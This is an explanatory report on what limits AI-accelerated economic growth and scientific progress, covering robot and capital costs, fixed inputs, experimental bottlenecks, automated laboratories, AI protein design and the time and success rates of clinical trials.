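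Epoch AI says the extra wait per step might be half as long as it assumed. Colossus, xAI's first large data centre, took 122 days to build, while similar projects take up to two years. Chip factories are harder to speed up because their machines, mainly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need more time to get the factory working well.

### Robots and factories

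AI running on chips can take over office work, but it also needs machines that act on the physical world to build houses, nurse patients or mine copper. How fast the economy could grow therefore depends on what those machines cost.

Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which AI can do all human work and technology otherwise stands still. People save a share s of output and spend it on more AI workers and more capital. The economy then grows by at least 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than

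s^(10/7) × $150,000

They put the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough for explosive growth, and many rich countries have saved that much. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, as some estimates allow, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in less than a decade.

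This cost leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu say an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs about $100,000, though the price could fall a lot as factories make more of them. In their model, the growth rate is proportional to the saving rate and to the cost of a worker raised to the power −0.7. If every AI worker needed a $100,000 robot, a saving rate of 20% would give growth of about 7% a year instead of 30%. Reaching 30% would take a saving rate of about 83%, which no country could sustain. With robots at $15,000 each, a 20% saving rate would give growth of about 18%.

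These figures are too pessimistic in some ways, since many jobs need no robot and a robot working day and night could replace several people, but they are also too optimistic because the model treats wear and obsolescence as negligible. They show that a growth forecast based only on the price of computing can be several times too high if much of the remaining work is physical.

Factories take time as well as money to build. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth would require the world's stock of physical capital to grow by about 30% a year. The closest precedent they find is China, where growth stayed around 10% a year for a long time and peaked at about 15%. At 10% a year, the stock of machines and buildings doubles in a little over seven years, at 15% in five, and at 30% in under three.

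Doubling China's best rate does not seem far-fetched to them if AI helps with the building. But China was catching up, so it could buy machines that other countries had already designed and sell to a much larger world market. The world as a whole can do neither. Chip packaging is probably the more hopeful precedent, since capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years once customers were desperate for it. But turbine makers facing a similar rush have chosen to expand slowly. AI could design factories and perhaps run them, but the owners would still have to believe that demand would last before building them.

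In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth is slightly slower if new machines take a few years to come into service, but it still exceeds 30% in their main case. Capital prevents explosive growth only if investment adjusts much more slowly than the economy grows.

### Land, sunlight and minerals

Fixed inputs must eventually stop growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could first grow about a hundredfold, even if each unit of it kept needing as much land and energy as today. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes less than 18 years. If AI took over all work within two decades, growth could therefore be explosive for most of that time before these limits ended it.

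Their figures for land actually allow a 67-fold increase, and only by building on every farm and forest, so the practical limit would be lower. But output can grow faster than land use. A taller building puts more floor space on the same plot, and better software needs no extra land.

Erdil and Besiroglu also derive a threshold for how much fixed inputs can matter before they stop growth from accelerating. For growth to keep accelerating, doubling every input that investment can increase has to raise output by a factor of at least 2^0.68, or about 1.6. The 0.68 figure comes from Bloom and colleagues' measurements of how quickly ideas get harder to find. It means growth can accelerate as long as fixed inputs take less than 32% of all costs. Current estimates put the exponent for labour and capital together well above 0.68, so Erdil and Besiroglu think the economy meets this condition by a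 wide margin.

An economy that passes the test comfortably today could fail it within a decade of explosive growth, because a scarce input's share of costs rises as the economy grows when σ is below 1. At σ = 1, the fixed input in the earlier example stays at 5% of costs and never reaches the threshold. At σ = 0.5, its share reaches 32% when everything else has grown about ninefold and output about 6.4-fold. From then on, growth no longer accelerates unless inventors find ways to use less of the fixed input.

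Erdil and Besiroglu also draw a rougher estimate from history. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since farming began, and in that time one new limit appeared, when population stopped growing along with output. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another limit appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They settle on a much lower probability, partly because the rapid spread of AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if such a limit exists. The 40% estimate rests on a single event, so it can't support much confidence either way.

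Minerals are not on their list of the most plausible limits, and they fit neither category neatly. The Earth contains a fixed amount of copper, but miners have extracted only a small part of it. Higher prices make poorer ores worth digging up and old cables worth recycling. A new mine takes years to open, so a sudden rise in demand for copper would at first cause long queues and high prices, like the rise in demand for turbines. Copper would begin to limit growth the way land does only much later, when the remaining ores are so poor that each tonne takes far more energy and machinery to extract.

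## Laboratory and field experiments

Experiments supply facts that nobody can work out from existing knowledge. If two theories fit every measurement so far, more thinking can show where their predictions differ, but only a new measurement can show which is right. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman as saying that a proposed law of nature is wrong "if it disagrees with experiment".

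Better reasoning can still reduce the number of experiments needed, because researchers often overlook what their existing results imply. The time saved depends on what makes the experiments slow.

### Number, duration and order

How long a set of experiments takes depends on how many a laboratory can run at once, how long each one lasts, and how many must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of 100 experiments, each experiment takes a week, and the laboratory can run ten at once. Each round then takes ten weeks.

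| Laboratory | Length of the project |
|---|---|
| 10 experiments at once | 100 weeks |
| 100 at once | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 at once | 10 weeks |
| 10 at once, but only 20 experiments needed per round | 20 weeks |
| 100 at once, but only five rounds needed | 5 weeks |
| 100 at once, each lasting half a week | 5 weeks |

Money and robots shorten the project from 100 weeks to 10. Shortening it further requires quicker experiments or fewer rounds.

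A laboratory can sometimes use extra equipment to avoid waiting for results. Suppose a catalyst stops working above some temperature, and a chemist wants to know which of 1,024 narrow ranges that temperature falls in. Each test takes a week and shows whether the catalyst still works at one temperature.

- Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes 10 tests and ten weeks.
- Running 31 evenly spaced tests at a time takes 62 tests and two weeks.
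- Testing every boundary between ranges at once takes 1,023 tests and one week.

The number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of steps skipped. Replacing twenty such steps with a single round would take more than a million tests. The chemist must also be able to list all the tests in advance. A plant breeder who crosses the best seedlings of each generation cannot do this, because the next generation does not exist yet.

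### Choosing better experiments

Testing the ranges one at a time from the coldest up could take the chemist 1,023 tests, so choosing tests well cuts the number about a hundredfold. When the possible answers are equally likely, no yes-or-no test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of them, so even a superhuman chemist could not guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests. To need fewer, the chemist would have to know beforehand that some ranges are likelier, or have a better instrument, such as a sensor that tracks the catalyst as it slowly warms up and might find the answer in one run.

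Software can make this choice systematically. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a rule that picks the experiment with the highest value of

expected usefulness + η · information − λ · cost − κ · risk

where η (eta), λ (lambda) and κ (kappa) are weights that the researchers set. A high η favours experiments that teach a lot, even if they are unlikely to produce a good material themselves. After each result, the software updates the probability of every possible explanation and chooses again.

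In one search for a catalyst to make propylene, this kind of selection cut the time from an estimated 60 weeks of conventional work to 5 weeks, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). Chemists contributed to the saving by editing the software's model to include what they knew about which molecules stick to the catalyst during the reaction.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Mathematicians need no samples or instruments, so these limits don't apply to them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs and confirmed the next day that all the steps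 were valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and computers checked the AI-assisted proof in about a day. People still helped find it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge began in an easier setting, then moved the search to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a vital suggestion near the end. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts also have to confirm that the statement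 written in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. No paper accompanied the code to explain it, so people may take much longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it.

### Protein design

A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell, and it can be the starting point for a drug. Computers can design one in hours or days, but a laboratory has to make it and measure whether it binds.

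In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported binding against all five targets tested. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs, 35 bound (10.9%). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported 19%. GPT-6.2 did much better when it only had to rewrite parts of existing therapeutic antibodies, where 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still bound.

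*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger test that Anthropic ran. Two Claude models received the names of 16 targets, a 16,000-word protocol and a computing budget. In campaigns of 24 to 48 hours, they researched the targets, installed open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. People chose the targets, ordered the proteins and interpreted the measurements. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. One target clumped together during testing, so its 120 designs could not be assessed. Of the other 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories, says it did not know which model had designed which protein.

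The computing budget was $50,000 for a campaign against 14 targets, or about $120 per design, not including the cost of making and testing the proteins.

Hit rates depend heavily on the target, so comparing them across studies is risky. Biohub's ESMFold2 model produced small binders with hit rates of 36% to 88% and antibody-derived binders with hit rates of 15% to 29%, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026). Claude's designs all failed against one target. The protein RBX1 allows a fairer comparison, because an open competition had produced 9 binders for it from 245 designs, while Claude produced 28 from 90.

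The change over time is much larger than any of these differences. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, whereas recent methods need tens to hundreds. Better design has therefore removed most of the experiments from this step. At a hit rate of 27%, finding one binder takes 3.7 tests on average, so even perfect designs could reduce the number of tests by at most another factor of 3.7.

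Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages (forming a question, finding an idea, designing candidates and testing them) and multiply the productivity of the stages together. In their model, doubling the productivity of any stage doubles total output, no matter how productive that stage already is. This describes research fairly well while the hit rate is rising from one in thousands to one in four, but not as it approaches 100%, because further progress then depends on how many tests the laboratory can run. A protein that binds also still has to prove safe and effective in animals and people.

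### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses each result to choose the next ones. One of the largest trials so far connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The aim was to make proteins more cheaply, using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. R&D World reports that GPT-5 designed and analysed 36,000 experiments over six months with little human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that this cut the protein's production cost by 40%. That figure does not measure the cost of the research.

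Ginkgo's laboratory averaged about 200 experiments a day. If each reaction took four hours, running 36,000 of them one at a time would take more than sixteen years, so the speed came mostly from running many at once.

Throughput figures are hard to compare when they count different kinds of output. *Infrastructure First* (2026) cites one laboratory that made more than two new materials a day and another that could make 6,048 thin films a day, and says a chemist working by hand rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day. The chemist's count is higher than the first laboratory's and about 600 times lower than the second's, but these differences mostly reflect how much work a new material, a film and a reaction each take. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that throughput reports include the length of each batch, the number of machines running in parallel,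 and the cost of failed attempts and retries.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new inorganic materials around the clock, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots often cannot recover, so a graduate student gets an alert, logs in, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. People also refine the machines and decide what to investigate.

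Small error rates matter in long runs. If a run takes 500 robot movements and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 61% of runs finish without a fault. At 99% per movement, fewer than 1% do. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) explain that laboratories often program robot arms for exact positions, so a misplaced object can stop the whole run. They staged three typical faults: a transfer that halts halfway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Operators then fixed the faults with a remotely controlled arm. The study was small and focused on which controls were easiest to use, so it does not measure how much working time such repairs would save.

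A laboratory can also run smoothly and reach a wrong conclusion. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported dozens of new materials in *Nature*. They later corrected the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A prototype at Google caught a similar mistake at an earlier stage. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes how the prototype's AI agents appeared to have found a better molecule, until a control experiment showed that it did not recognise the target. The agents changed their design rules, and the next round went better. Google's researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

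These laboratories can run more experiments at once. They also avoid losing nights and weekends between rounds, which matters when each round is short. But if people spend half of a project's original time deciding what to study and interpreting the results, making samples a hundred times faster less than doubles the project's pace.

### Simulation in place of tests

A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists already know the equations that govern the result, or have enough data to train a model that predicts it. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), for example, AI agents used software based on quantum mechanics to calculate the properties of candidate molecules, so nobody had to make them. Of 44 attempts, 39 succeeded, with a median time of 6.5 minutes. The whole session took just over six hours, and the language models cost $13. A person sent the agents 24 messages during the session.

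The protein campaigns relied heavily on models trained on data to discard weak candidates before anyone paid to make them. Anthropic tested several such filters on 3,532 earlier designs, of which 391 were known to bind. On a scale where 1 means every true binder ranks above every failure, the best combination of models scored 0.66, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold3, the best previous filter. In the later campaigns, Claude ranked the designs for each target, and 49% of its first choices bound, compared with 27% of all designs. The ranking is therefore useful, but about half of the top choices still fail in the laboratory.

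OpenAI developed a protein model for work with the company Retro Biosciences. In describing the model, OpenAI says that tests done only on computers are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins.

Predicting what a protein does is harder than predicting its shape, partly because data on function are scarce. The UniProt database contains more than 250 million protein sequences, but Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* notes that fewer than 0.1% have descriptions of their function based on experiments. Researchers can use a model to predict the rest, but those predictions still need experimental confirmation, and they are least reliable for proteins unlike any that a laboratory has studied. Automated laboratories could produce the missing measurements in bulk, which would reduce the number of experiments needed later, at least for properties that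 robots can measure quickly.

### Slow instruments and growing seasons

Reactions in a tube and experiments on thin films suit automation because they are small, cheap and quick. Particle physics is at the other extreme. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva. Better ideas might have made the collider cheaper or the analysis of its collisions quicker, but confirming that the particle existed would still have required a machine powerful enough to produce it. Once running, such a machine provides data on enormous numbers of collisions, but questions that need higher energies have to wait for a more powerful one.

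In farming, experiments are cheap, but growing seasons make them slow. Breeders can grow up to six generations of spring wheat a year under lamps that lengthen the day. But to measure a variety's yield in the field, they need a full season, and usually several, since a variety that thrives in a wet year may fail in a dry one. They can save some of those years by spending more to plant in many climates at once, or to use both hemispheres and get two seasons a year. Artificial intelligence could help them choose which varieties to test, but it would not make the wheat in field trials ripen sooner.

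Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that the most likely limit in chip research, robotics and biomedicine is how fast researchers can run experiments. It still forecasts that AI will add 3% to 9% a year to economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end because of bottlenecks.

### Why AI has done more in mathematics

If experiments are a bottleneck, we would expect faster progress in mathematics than in laboratory science. But that difference could also reflect how easily people and computers can check the answers. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that checking a candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no effort, so AI can generate huge numbers of them and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

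Besides saving time, automatic checking lets developers train a model on millions of mathematics problems, which may make the model better at mathematical thinking itself. If that is the main reason AI is further ahead in mathematics than in biology, faster laboratories would not close the gap at once, because models would first need time to learn from the new results. The written record also matters, because mathematicians publish nearly everything needed to follow a proof, while much of what biologists would like to know, such as the function of most proteins, is not written down.

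Fields with neither laboratories nor easy checks can help separate these explanations. Philosophy needs no equipment, but no program can tell philosophers whether an argument is right. If the absence of experiments were enough, AI should have transformed philosophy too, but it has produced nothing there with the standing of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (though it is hard to say what such a result would look like). Binder design also suggests that easy checks matter. It needs a laboratory, but the test is standard and gives a fairly clear answer, and AI has made rapid progress.

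Quick and reliable feedback therefore seems to matter more than whether a test is physical. This is compatible with the bottleneck account, since slow feedback holds back research whether it delays a project or keeps AI from learning. Investment in faster, more accurate measurement could thus both shorten current projects and help train better models for later ones. The benefit is smallest where the outcome itself takes years to appear.

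## Clinical trials: where the time goes and what AI has changed

A drug trial needs patients, who are scarce, and time for their illness to improve or get worse. Testing in people has three phases. Phase I establishes whether a drug is safe and at what dose. Phase II tests whether it seems to work in patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The company then applies for approval, which in the US comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table combines the FDA's typical figures for each phase, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, with the review time OpenAI reports.

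| Stage | Participants | Typical length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase III | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |
| FDA review | None | About 10 months | – |

A drug has to pass every stage, so its overall chance of success is the product of the success rates for each stage. By the FDA's figures, 6% to 7% of drugs that enter phase I reach review. OpenAI puts the share that win approval at 7.9%, and Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts it at about 10%. Estimates for single phases differ more. Teslo gives an average of 57.8% for phase III, about twice the FDA's figure.

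The examples that follow assume success rates of 50% in phase I, 30% in phase II, 58% in phase III and 90% at review, which multiply to 7.8%. Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase I, 500 then reach phase II, 150 reach phase III, 87 reach the regulator and 78 win approval. That is close to the 79 new medicines that companies launched worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). (The institute belongs to IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers.)

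Failures also explain much of what a new drug costs. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average cost of $704 million per new drug, with estimates from $318 million to $2.8 billion. If a company spends an average of $55 million on each drug that enters phase I, and 7.8% of those drugs are approved, each approval costs about $705 million.

### Where ten years go

Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024 and level with the 2022 peak, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Even at the long end of the FDA's ranges, the three phases take about six and a half years and the review less than one, which leaves more than two years. Companies spend some of that time on repeat trials within a phase, and some between trials, studying the last results and preparing the next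 trial. The IQVIA Institute found that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025.

A trial ends only when the last patient to join has finished follow-up. Its length is therefore roughly the time to prepare it, plus the time to recruit everyone, plus one patient's follow-up. Two trials of an asthma antibody from Generate Biomedicines show how much of that time recruitment can take. Each needs 786 people. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028. Results should follow in late 2028 or early 2029. Recruitment would take two years or more, and everything after it a year at most. Recruiting twice as fast would bring the results at least a year sooner.

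Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is a very different case. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so phase III trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, according to Teslo. If recruitment takes 16 months and follow-up takes four years, recruiting twice as fast shortens the trial by only an eighth.

AI can already draft trial documents, suggest which hospitals to use, search records for suitable patients and tidy up data. Brian O'Dwyer, who wrote the article in Applied Clinical Trials, thinks its greatest value may lie in coordinating whole programmes, including the handover from one trial to the next. He works for IQVIA, which sells help of this kind. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, quote a more sceptical investor, Bijan Salehizadeh, who fears that AI will be confined to easy jobs such as statistics and medical writing,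 and will not help sign up patients at hundreds or thousands of sites.

Average recruitment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. Part of the rise came from a larger share of cancer trials, which recruit more slowly than average, even though they recruited faster than before. AI tools may still have saved time, but not enough to outweigh other changes.

OpenAI notes that the FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so an instant decision would shorten total development time by less than a year.

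### If discovery took no time

OpenAI puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, including a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. If those 8.3 years run up to approval, the work before the first person takes the drug lasts 3.7 to 6.7 years. Eliminating that preclinical time would shorten the path by 31% to 45%. If clinical development instead takes 10 years, the 2025 median, and the preclinical time stays the same, the saving falls to 27% to 40%.

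Even these figures overstate the saving, because the early years include animal tests and making the drug, which still take time when software designs the molecule. If those steps still took a year and a half, the saving on OpenAI's original figures would be 18% to 35%. David Siderovski, a pharmacologist who has worked with such companies, told Fortune for *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) that firms using AI usually speed up one small part of the process, such as screening for promising molecules.

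Patients would get each drug several years sooner, which could matter enormously to someone with a fatal illness. But the number of new drugs per year would not change. If 1,000 candidates still entered phase I each year, 78 would still be approved.

### Ten times as many candidates

If AI also multiplies the number of drug candidates by ten, the effect depends on whether trials can grow too. If a phase I trial needs 60 participants, a phase II trial 300 and a phase III trial 1,500, all within the FDA's ranges, testing 1,000 candidates takes 435,000 participants. The table compares the effect of having ten times as many candidates with that of a fifth fewer drugs failing at a given phase.

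| Change | Yearly approvals if trials can grow | Yearly approvals with 435,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 78 |
| Ten times as many candidates | 783 | 78 |
| A fifth fewer failures in phase I (50% to 60% succeed) | 94 | 80 |
| A fifth fewer failures in phase II (30% to 44%) | 115 | 93 |
| A fifth fewer failures in phase III (58% to 66%) | 90 | 90 |
| All three improvements in success | 158 | 108 |

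When participants are scarce, extra candidates add nothing unless companies can tell which ones are better. Fewer failures in phase I add almost nothing, because the drugs that pass need phase II participants, and most of those drugs then fail. Fewer failures in phase II produce the largest gain in both columns. If trials can grow, the three modest improvements together double the number of approvals, because the success rates multiply.

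Even if every drug passed every stage, each approval would take 1,860 participants, so 435,000 participants would yield at most 234 new drugs a year, three times as many as today. Approving more would require more participants or smaller trials.

In a similar comparison, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026, Andreas Bender and co-authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development. Shaywitz (2026), one of the co-authors, reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that better clinical success had the greatest effect, especially around phase II. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that a company saves $383 million per approved drug if it raises its phase II success rate from the industry median to the top quarter.

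Yet much of the work on AI goes into the earliest steps, especially finding molecules that bind to a target. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Researchers have plenty of data on binding and can check a prediction quickly. Bender and co-authors point out that public databases already list more than a million molecules with known biological activity, while marketed drugs number in the thousands.

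Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, expects the extra drug candidates to lower the industry's productivity for three to five years before it improves. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises his October 2026 essay. AI models learn from known drugs and targets, so they work best on similar ones. Small teams can now design molecules that once took a large company, and many aim at the same few proteins. Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects them to compete for safety testing, manufacturing and trial patients.

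Crowding also makes drugs more likely to fail together. If a target has a 30% chance of mattering in a disease, a hundred drugs against it have at most a 30% chance of producing one success. Ten drugs aimed at ten different targets with the same odds have a 97% chance of producing at least one, provided that each drug hits its target well. Booth acknowledges that if the crowded target is right, patients may end up with a better drug.

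AI did not start this crowding. Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company insitro, found that 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply. Cheap drug design lets more companies pursue targets that were already crowded.

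### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and Primack and Rychlewski report that very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond phase II.

The consultancy BCG published the first broad count of results in 2024. In it, 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase I, well above the usual rate, but about 40% passed phase II, which is close to normal. The sample was small, so these rates are uncertain. Four successes among ten drugs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

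A more recent count gives similar results. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares drugs that small companies developed using AI with drugs that similar companies developed without it. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI group passed phase I, a substantially higher share than in the other group. The two groups did about equally well in phase II, and too few drugs had finished phase III to compare. The AI group was also small in this count, because IQVIA included only programmes whose use of AI it could verify.

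Roland sees the phase II result as encouraging. If AI had only helped weak drugs pass phase I, more of them would have failed afterwards, and they did not. On that reading, AI has prevented some failures rather than delayed them. In the earlier example, raising phase I success from 50% to 75%, with everything else unchanged, would raise yearly approvals from 78 to 117 if the number of trial participants could grow, but only to 82 if it were fixed.

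Pearlman is less hopeful. Phase I mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug and how their bodies process it, and a well-designed molecule does better on both. But phase II tests whether hitting the target helps the patient, and a better molecule cannot make up for a wrong target. Booth's observation about crowding also suggests that if AI companies favour familiar targets, some of their phase I success may come from choosing targets that others had already shown to be safe.

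Rentosertib is the best test of whether AI can also find a drug's target. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to propose both the molecule and the protein it blocks. A lead investigator on the drug's phase IIa trial (a small, early phase II trial) says nobody had linked that protein to fibrosis before. In the trial, which had 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was short and only some of the patients took the highest dose.

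The phase III trial began in September 2026, with about 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Each will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. This trial alone will take about three years, however quickly AI found the drug.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda acquired from Nimbus Therapeutics, is closer to reaching patients. In two phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA expects to decide in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target, and Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Because the target was already known, approval would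 be good evidence for computer-aided chemistry but weak evidence that AI can find new biology.

Some AI-discovered drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug did not get beyond an early trial. AIAIAI.FYI lists another AI candidate that failed in phase IIa. Since about nine in ten drugs fail anyway, a few failures are weak evidence against the method.

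All these results come from older tools. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, years before the models that designed protein binders in 2026. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* makes the general point in its title. Most drugs designed by today's models will finish phase II around the end of the decade, so trial results so far can't show how good they are.

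### Better targets

Choosing better targets would directly reduce failures in phase II. Koller divides drug research into three jobs: linking a disease to a mechanism, finding a drug that acts on the mechanism, and matching the drug to patients. Most of AI's visible progress has been in the second. Koller describes the result as keys for the wrong locks, meaning drugs that act on the wrong targets. A drug can also fail in phase II because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because the trial was badly designed, but strong evidence that a target drives the disease considerably improves the odds of success.

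According to IQVIA, companies such as Pfizer and AstraZeneca tripled their success rates by choosing projects more strictly. AI could help others do the same if it had the right data. Koller argues that it mostly doesn't, because huge collections of cell measurements cover few of the conditions that matter in patients. Teslo adds that the most useful data come from people, and therefore from trials. Better models need more trial results, which companies get only as fast as they run trials. Small early trials are the quickest way to get useful results, because they can teach researchers a lot about biology in months.

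Companies can also use AI to try to predict which trials will fail, and drop those drugs first. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reviews a model that predicts approval with a score of 0.78 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the model's most useful inputs included the results of earlier trials and the company's past record. Neither helps much in judging a new molecule that nobody has yet taken, so the score is a poor guide to how well AI could pick the best 1,000 of 10,000 new candidates.

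### Choosing patients and replacing the control group

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how large the drug's effect is compared with the ordinary variation between patients. If the effect is half as large, the trial needs four times as many people. If a drug works in only a quarter of patients, the average effect across all patients is a quarter of the effect in responders, so a trial that enrolls everyone needs sixteen times as many people as a trial that enrolls only responders.

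A trial that needs 1,600 unselected patients would need only 100 if all of them were responders. Doctors would have to screen about 400 people to find them, a quarter of the original number. In trials like the asthma ones, where recruitment takes most of the time, this could save a year or more. It would not shorten the follow-up, and it requires a test that identifies responders before treatment. AI is well suited to finding such tests, but the shortage of human data limits this work just as it limits the search for drug targets.

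A simulated control group would also reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Normally about half the patients receive a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers could instead use the records of earlier patients, or a model's forecast of how each treated patient would have fared without the drug. Replacing half of the control group would cut recruitment by a quarter, and replacing all of it would cut recruitment by half. Follow-up would still take as long as before.

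Simulated controls can mislead if the forecast is wrong. In the rentosertib trial, the highest dose and the placebo differed by about 119 millilitres. If a model had overestimated the natural decline by 60 millilitres, a drug with half the benefit would have looked just as good. Random assignment protects against this error because both groups come from the same pool of patients at the same time. Simulated controls are safer when the disease is predictable and the effect is large, or when they add to a real control group instead of replacing it.

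### Measuring benefit sooner

Only a quicker measure of benefit shortens the follow-up itself. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that predicts how patients will fare later, as bone density predicts fractures. Using surrogates can also attract investment, according to a 2015 study of cancer research cited by Teslo. For blood cancers, the FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

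AI could search old trials for measurements that predict later outcomes. Researchers must then show that a drug that improves the measurement also helps patients, which may not be true even when the measurement usually predicts the outcome. They need trials that recorded both the measurement and the outcome. The work might take months if those data already exist, but otherwise the first trial has to run until the outcomes appear, and only later trials are shorter.

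Getting bone density accepted as a measure in osteoporosis trials took 12 years, according to Teslo, who blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process more than scientific difficulty. Shaywitz, who worked on such measures at Merck, says it was hard to persuade even colleagues to stop a project because of one. There is also little profit in validating a new measure, because competitors can then use it too, whereas a company can patent a molecule.

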